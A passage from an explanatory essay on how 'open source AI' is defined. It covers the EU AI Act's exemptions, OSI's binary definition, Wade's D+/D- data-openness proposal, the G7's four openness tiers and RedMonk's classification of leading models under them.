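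The Act, however, draws its line in a different place from OSI. There are four open source exemptions, according to Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* (2025). The one that matters most for model developers is in Article 53. Normally the provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for regulators and supply information to companies that build on the model. The Act waives both duties if the provider

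- releases the model under a free and open source licence that allows access, use, modification and distribution, and
- publishes the weights, along with information on the model's architecture and use.

A related article exempts providers outside the EU from appointing a representative there. These exemptions do not apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations.

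The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it interprets these conditions. A licence fails if it allows only research use, or if it requires a separate agreement once a product has more than a certain number of users. The provider may not charge for the model, or offer it solely through a website that carries paid advertising. OSI accepts no restrictions on use, but the Commission lets licensors include "specific, safety-oriented terms" against uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, provided the terms are proportionate and don't discriminate.

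BLOOM might therefore qualify in Europe despite its RAIL licence. This is far from certain, because the Commission also writes in the same guidelines that a licence should allow use without restrictions beyond attribution and share-alike terms. The guidelines aren't legally binding either, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

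Mistral 7B probably qualifies as well, because the exemption doesn't require any training code or data. This is roughly the loophole Dingemanse had warned about, in which a company gets legal relief by putting an open licence on its weights while disclosing little else. The Commission notes that releasing a model under an open licence doesn't necessarily reveal much about its training data, so exempt providers must still publish a summary of their training content and have a copyright policy.

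The legal argument shows that regulators need yes/no rules, but not that they need OSI's rule or a single threshold for every duty. A company gets the AI Act's exemption by meeting the Act's own conditions, whatever OSI calls its model, which also weakens Maffulli's claim that the Act makes the open source label more tempting.

### The label and the description

Supporters of a binary rule also argue from principle. When OSI released version 1.0, OpenForum Europe said the definition's most crucial feature was its position that open source is "not a gradient, it is a binary". *There are no “Degrees of Open”*, a later post on OSI's blog, rejects the idea of "80% open". The post acknowledges that projects differ in other ways. The database SQLite has few contributors and no public roadmap, while a global foundation backs the cloud software Kubernetes, but both are equally open source.

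The freedom to study a model is harder to treat this way, because it depends on how much a developer discloses, which is a matter of degree. OSI's requirement of "sufficiently detailed" information sets a minimum level of disclosure. OpenForum Europe partly concedes this when it says that the line may need clarifying in new contexts and that people's understanding of the necessary data information will evolve. A minimum can still be a good idea, and it is compatible with grading, as when universities give marks out of a hundred and also set a pass mark.

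The two sides ended up close on the label itself. Dingemanse called OSI's goal "eminently reasonable and laudable" and agreed that Llama 3 and Mistral's models were not open source. His remaining objection to the definition was about data, and Ferraioli, who supported the binary rule, agreed with him on that. Maffulli suggested adding a column at the end of the index to show whether each system passed the OSAID, and did not ask Dingemanse to take the index down. Dingemanse said the column would be fairly easy to add.

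They differed more over how to describe the systems that fail. Maffulli thought any official talk of "almost" would weaken the label. Chestek would not accept a "partial" mark for a licence, because a licence either complies with the Open Source Definition or doesn't. Dingemanse wanted to keep track of very open models even when their licences were restrictive, because the models are still useful for research and teaching. For example, a scientist who wants to know why a model gives a certain answer can learn a lot from BLOOM but very little from Mistral 7B.

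## Schemes that combine a threshold with labelled levels

### OSAID compliance as an overlay

Maffulli suggested adding an OSAID column to Dingemanse's index, which would put a pass/fail result next to a ranking without changing either. He suggested something similar for the Model Openness Framework (MOF) in *Why and how to certify Open Source AI*, a 2024 thread on OSI's forum, where he wrote that compliance with the OSAID "could become an overlay of the MOF". The result could appear on the Linux Foundation's online tool or anywhere else people would look for it.

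Maffulli's reason was practical. He thought OSI's validation had shown that the wording of the definition caused less trouble than finding the components of a system someone else had built. Developers already list their components on the Linux Foundation's tool, so a single entry could produce both a class under the MOF and a yes or no under the OSAID. He thought the tool might become an industry standard because of the Linux Foundation's size, but he acknowledged that people might prefer another framework, such as Mozilla's.

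An overlay has the advantage that the two sets of requirements don't have to fit together. Some models would be shown as passing the threshold but having no class, which looks odd but is accurate.

The tool is weakest on data information. It can record that a developer has published a description of the training data, but somebody has to read the description and decide whether it is detailed enough. OSI didn't want to certify individual systems, so in practice developers would judge their own descriptions, and those who had provided little detail would have the most to gain from being lenient. The overlay also needed a list of acceptable terms for every component. Maffulli noted that nobody had yet asked OSI's licence committee whether it would review licences for data and documentation, or terms for model parameters.

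He wasn't much worried about borderline cases. He said the software definitions had also provoked furious arguments, and people could recognise open source AI fairly easily by generalising from examples like Pythia and OLMo. That works for models whose developers release nearly everything, but it helps less when a developer describes the data without releasing it.

### Wade's D+ and D-

Karsten Wade, one of the volunteers who had reviewed Grok, tried to deal with those models in autumn 2024. He suggested two labels in *Proposal to handle Data Openness in the Open Source AI definition* (Wade, 2024). "OSAI D+" would mean open source AI with open training data. "OSAI D-" would mean that the developer had opened everything else but could not reasonably release the data, for reasons outside its control.

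He sorted developers into four quadrants by their rights to the data and by what he called their integrity, roughly whether they would share the data if they could.

| Quadrant | The developer's position | Label |
|---|---|---|
| N | Has the rights to the data and releases it with everything else | D+ |
| P | Would release the data but has a legitimate reason not to; releases everything else | D- |
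| M | Has the rights but chooses to withhold the data or the software | None |
| O | Has no rights to the data, or chooses not to license anything; fully closed | None |

P and M are hard to tell apart from outside, since neither kind of developer publishes the data. Wade also included in M developers who can't prove where their data came from, or who suspect they have no right to it and hope nobody will find out. His example of a possible D- was OpenVLA, a model for controlling robots. He thought its makers had been so diligent about opening the rest of their work that they would probably have released the dataset if they could.

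Maffulli liked the diagram as a way to explain the legal issues. Another contributor immediately asked who would verify the reasons, since outsiders can't check a developer's rights to data they haven't seen.

Wade's answer was self-certification. He took the idea from the developer certificate of origin, a statement in which a programmer certifies that they have the right to contribute a piece of code. His version for datasets would work like this:

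1. The developer picks a licence with a clause for the data exception.
2. The developer completes a checklist in the licence and may use the exception only after meeting every criterion.
3. The developer publishes the completed checklist.
4. If anyone later proves an answer false or misleading, the developer loses the licence and the right to use any licence that complies with the definition.

Wade expected some people to lie, but he thought that having to lie in writing, in a form a court might enforce, would make it riskier than it was worth. He hadn't settled what the checklist should contain. He accepted both legal reasons (mainly copyright and privacy law) and ethical ones, such as when a dataset could expose or embarrass people without breaking any law. Another contributor thought the ethical category was not clearly defined and that companies could pass off commercial reasons as ethical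 ones.

One supporter of D+ and D- had always wanted two tiers, with the OSAID name reserved for systems with open data, but thought this politically impossible for OSI. They saw D+ and D- as the next best thing because the two levels created an "improvement" path. Users and funders could criticise a developer for publishing a D- system, and the developer could work towards D+ and take credit for reaching it.

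This repeats the argument about near misses, which fits Wade's scheme badly. Wade reserved D- for developers who *can't* release their data, so a developer who could move up to D+ by trying harder belongs in quadrant M and shouldn't have a label. Some D- teams could still move up, for example by replacing their restricted data or getting permission to share it, but an improvement path mostly makes sense if D- is open to anyone who withholds data, which Wade was trying to prevent.

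### Why Wade withdrew the proposal

Several people objected that open source software has no such tiers. One wrote that nobody would call a program open source if its makers kept two libraries proprietary, however well they documented them. The same contributor compared weights to a compiled program, arguing that if every compiled copy of the database PostgreSQL vanished, anyone with the source code could compile it again, but nobody outside Meta could rebuild Llama's weights without the data and code. Another critic, thesteve0, suggested that the database company MongoDB might as well come back and say that it would meet the definition if OSI relaxed one principle.

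Wade replied that software already has boundaries that AI lacks. A proprietary application can use open source libraries and an open source database, and nobody thinks the application changes the status of the database. He compared D- to the LGPL, a version of the GNU licence written to let other programs use a free library more easily, and thought AI might need something similar for training data. The comparison is limited because the LGPL only governs how a free component can be combined with a proprietary one. The library remains free software, but the LGPL doesn't make the combination open source, and D- would have come closer to doing that.

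Another contributor pointed out that a company could publish a different dataset from the one it had trained on and claim D+. If a whistleblower revealed the switch, the model's legal status might suddenly change for everyone who had built on it. This problem affects any rule that requires data, including a single threshold.

Wade then withdrew the proposal, which he now called a straw proposal meant to stir up discussion. He gave three reasons.

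He expected developers to drop the "D-", so people would see "Open Source AI D+" and "Open Source AI" but almost never "Open Source AI D-". New York's health department can make restaurants display their grades, but OSI had no trademark on the term and couldn't make anyone display a poor grade.

He had also come to think that an exception for the 0.1% of cases that deserved it would, as he wrote, open the door to the other 99.9%. A company with legal worries about its data won't announce them, so OSI would have to accept unexplained claims. The figures are rhetorical, but the point about incentives seems right, and it makes self-certification unworkable. The checklist only works if developers disclose their reasons, and those with the best legal reasons may be the least willing to disclose them.

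Finally, he argued on principle that a definition that let a fundamental component stay closed would put at risk other fields that had kept to the same freedoms, such as open science and open hardware. In his view, developers of medical models trained on private records could call only the code "open source" and would have to call the weights "open weights". If the combination needed its own name, he suggested one without the word "open", such as "Fair Source AI". Others in the proposal's thread agreed that a definition either fully protects the four freedoms or doesn't.

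OSI's single label has this problem too, because without a trademark OSI can't stop a company from calling a closed model open source. Under Wade's scheme, though, OSI itself would have given the company most of the phrase. Wade concluded that OSI might be unable to prevent the misuse but did not have to approve of it.

Version 1.0, which OSI released soon afterwards, gives the plain name "open source AI" to qualifying systems, with no "D-", whether or not their developers can share all the data. Unlike Wade's D-, it doesn't require developers to certify a reason for withholding data. Two days before the release, jzb (2024), an editor at the technology news site LWN, was coming to favour two names in *Why not two licences?*, one for systems with everything but the data and one for a "gold standard" that included it.

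### The G7's four tiers

On 29 May 2026, in Paris, the G7 digital and technology ministers approved a statement on the language of AI openness. They wrote that the openness of an AI "is not binary" and "exists on a spectrum" (G7, 2026). They named five elements that determine openness: use restrictions, weights, deployment code (the code needed to run the model), training code and training data. They then defined four tiers. In every tier, the developer releases the weights and the deployment code free of charge.

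| Tier | Licence | Training code | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Source AI with Open Data | Open source | Required | Required in full |
| Open Source AI | Open source | Required | Required, except where sharing is legally or technically impossible; then data information |
| Open Weights AI | Open source | Not required | Not required |
| Weights Available AI | Restricts use, for example by purpose, country or commercial use | Not required | Not required |

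The statement is "a non-binding reference" and does not change existing laws. The ministers encourage G7 members to adopt the tiers and describe them as an initial attempt.

Each tier is a pass/fail test, as in the MOF, although the tiers are described as a spectrum. The lowest boundary is OSI's old threshold for software. The ministers define an open source licence as one that permits use, inspection, modification and redistribution without restrictions, and refer readers to the lists kept by OSI and the GNU project. A model under any other licence can't rank above Weights Available, whatever else its developer publishes.

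That awkwardly puts BLOOM, because of its RAIL licence, in the bottom tier with Llama 2, while Mistral 7B probably qualifies as Open Weights, one tier higher. Dingemanse had wanted the opposite order for BLOOM and Mistral 7B. The ministers partly make up for this by asking anyone who calls an AI "open" to state, at a minimum, which components are available and whether they carry restrictions. Those details give readers much more information than the tier's name does.

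The top two tiers look a lot like D+ and D-, but the ministers put the qualifier on the better one. A developer gained by dropping the "D-" under Wade's scheme, whereas one who drops "with Open Data" under the G7 scheme makes its model sound less open than it is. The G7 scheme therefore avoids Wade's first problem without needing a trademark.

The ministers don't avoid the second problem, because they name nobody to check whether sharing the data is really impossible and don't ask the developer to publish a reason. They also permit different excuses from Wade. He accepted ethical reasons, which the ministers leave out. They accept technical impossibility, whereas a contributor to Wade's thread had said that withholding data because of technical limits or the cost of publication doesn't count as open. A dataset may be too large for a small laboratory to host, and the ministers don't explain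 whether that makes sharing it impossible or just expensive.

The ministers took their text on data information almost word for word from OSI. The sentence introducing the list of items reads "This must should include", possibly because the negotiators never settled whether the list was compulsory.

### OSI's part in the G7 text

According to the Open Source Initiative (2026), its staff spent three months helping to draft the statement and took part in the negotiations, online and in Paris. Duane O'Brien, by then OSI's executive director, presented a summary to the ministers. OSI wrote that the Open Source AI tier broadly follows the OSAID, with two changes. Developers may withhold data only where sharing it is legally or technically impossible, and they need to supply data information only for the data they withhold. The tier is therefore stricter than OSAID 1.0 about withholding data, but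 more lenient about documenting data that anyone can download.

A year earlier, OSI had published *There are no “Degrees of Open”: why Openness is binary*, which its May 2025 newsletter highlighted. OSI called the idea that "openness is a spectrum" a flawed premise that the open source community had to push back on. In 2026, OSI helped write a document with four principles, one of which is headed "AI Openness is a spectrum".

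The two positions are compatible if openness is a scale and "open source" applies only above a certain point on it. The Open Source Initiative (OSI) had moved towards this reading by September 2025. In its *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025), Maffulli acknowledged that some people describe openness as a spectrum, but answered that OSI sees *open source* as a "binary gate threshold". He compared the Linux and BSD operating systems, which have different kinds of licence but are both open source. The G7 tiers fit this reading well, because the threshold falls between Open Weights and Open Source AI, and "with Open Data" works like a distinction among models that have already passed it.

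The post from spring 2025 is harder to reconcile with the tiers, because OSI applied the binary rule there to openness itself. It wrote that software with restrictions "isn't partially open", and that a model released without details of its training data hasn't crossed the line, however open it feels. The name "Weights Available" fits that view, since it keeps the word "open" away from models with restricted licences, but "Open Weights" conflicts with it, because a developer can call a model "open" when the public knows nothing about its training data. OSI seems to have given up the claim that openness is binary and kept the weaker claim that open source status is, which was the one it needed to defend its definition.

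The Open Source Initiative (OSI) has since defended both kinds of release while keeping their names separate. In its 2026 newsletter *Why Openness Matters More Than Ever*, it argued against restricting American access to "Open Weights and Open Source AI".

### Two empty tiers

Days after the ministers met, the analyst firm RedMonk applied the tiers to the 68 models it tracks. *The G7 on Open Source vs Open Weights* (2026) classed 28 of them as closed, 20 as Weights Available and 20 as Open Weights, and placed none in either of the open source tiers.

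IBM had published detailed documentation of its training but not the code. Meta had released scripts for fine-tuning Llama. DeepSeek had come closest, releasing code for reinforcement learning and for distillation (training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs) but not the full pipeline.

The count of zero depends partly on the choice of models. RedMonk left out OLMo and Pythia, which provide data, code and weights, because they weren't competitive with the models in its sample. The count therefore shows only that the leading models aren't in the upper tiers, not that those tiers are empty. Before the G7 tiers existed, slides for the Open Source Initiative's *2025 affiliates town hall* (2025) similarly stated that none of the top commercial releases fit OSI's definition.

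Under the OSAID alone, all 40 models in the count would presumably have failed, whereas the G7 tiers divide them into two groups of 20. But this division depends entirely on the licence, so a reader could have made it with OSI's list of approved licences and no tiers. The tiers don't separate DeepSeek, which published part of its training code, from a company that published only weights and code for running them under the same kind of licence.

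RedMonk concluded that the G7 had written down a definition of open source AI and made it irrelevant at the same time. If no competitive model meets the definition, people will talk about "open weights" instead, at least until fully open models catch up. The firm compared this to 1998, when "open source" was coined as a clearer alternative to "free software", and thought it might be the best outcome available. Companies could benefit from the good reputation of "open" without stretching "open source" to cover use restrictions and missing data.

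This forecast about usage is plausible, because "open weights" describes what half of the non-closed models in the sample offer, and a company can use the term truthfully without releasing anything more. But the ministers didn't propose to retire "open source AI", which appears in the names of two of their tiers. RedMonk also doubted that the G7 could compel anyone to adopt its vocabulary, and asked whether governments or industry bodies should define such terms.

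### The next version of the definition

OSI never presented version 1.0 as final. In the same 2025 slides, it called the text a "conversation starter" and planned to collect the main problems during 2025, then run a process in 2026 to fix them by the last quarter of that year. When OSI advertised for a new executive director in autumn 2025, it listed building consensus on the next version among the duties.

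In autumn 2026 the Open Source Initiative (OSI) began a series of small meetings. OSI's *Open Source AI Salons* (2026) announced one in Raleigh on 21 October, alongside the All Things Open conference, and another in Barcelona on 27 October. They were to run under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they hear but not who said it. OSI invited people to "contribute perspectives on the future of the OSAID" and to help find areas of agreement and disagreement. In November, OSI's *Open Source AI Salons: Shaping the OSAID, Together* (2026) confirmed that the first meeting had taken place.

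The invitation doesn't mention levels or tiers, so OSI hasn't announced there that the next version will include them. Participants can still raise them, and OSI now has a four-tier scheme that it helped write.
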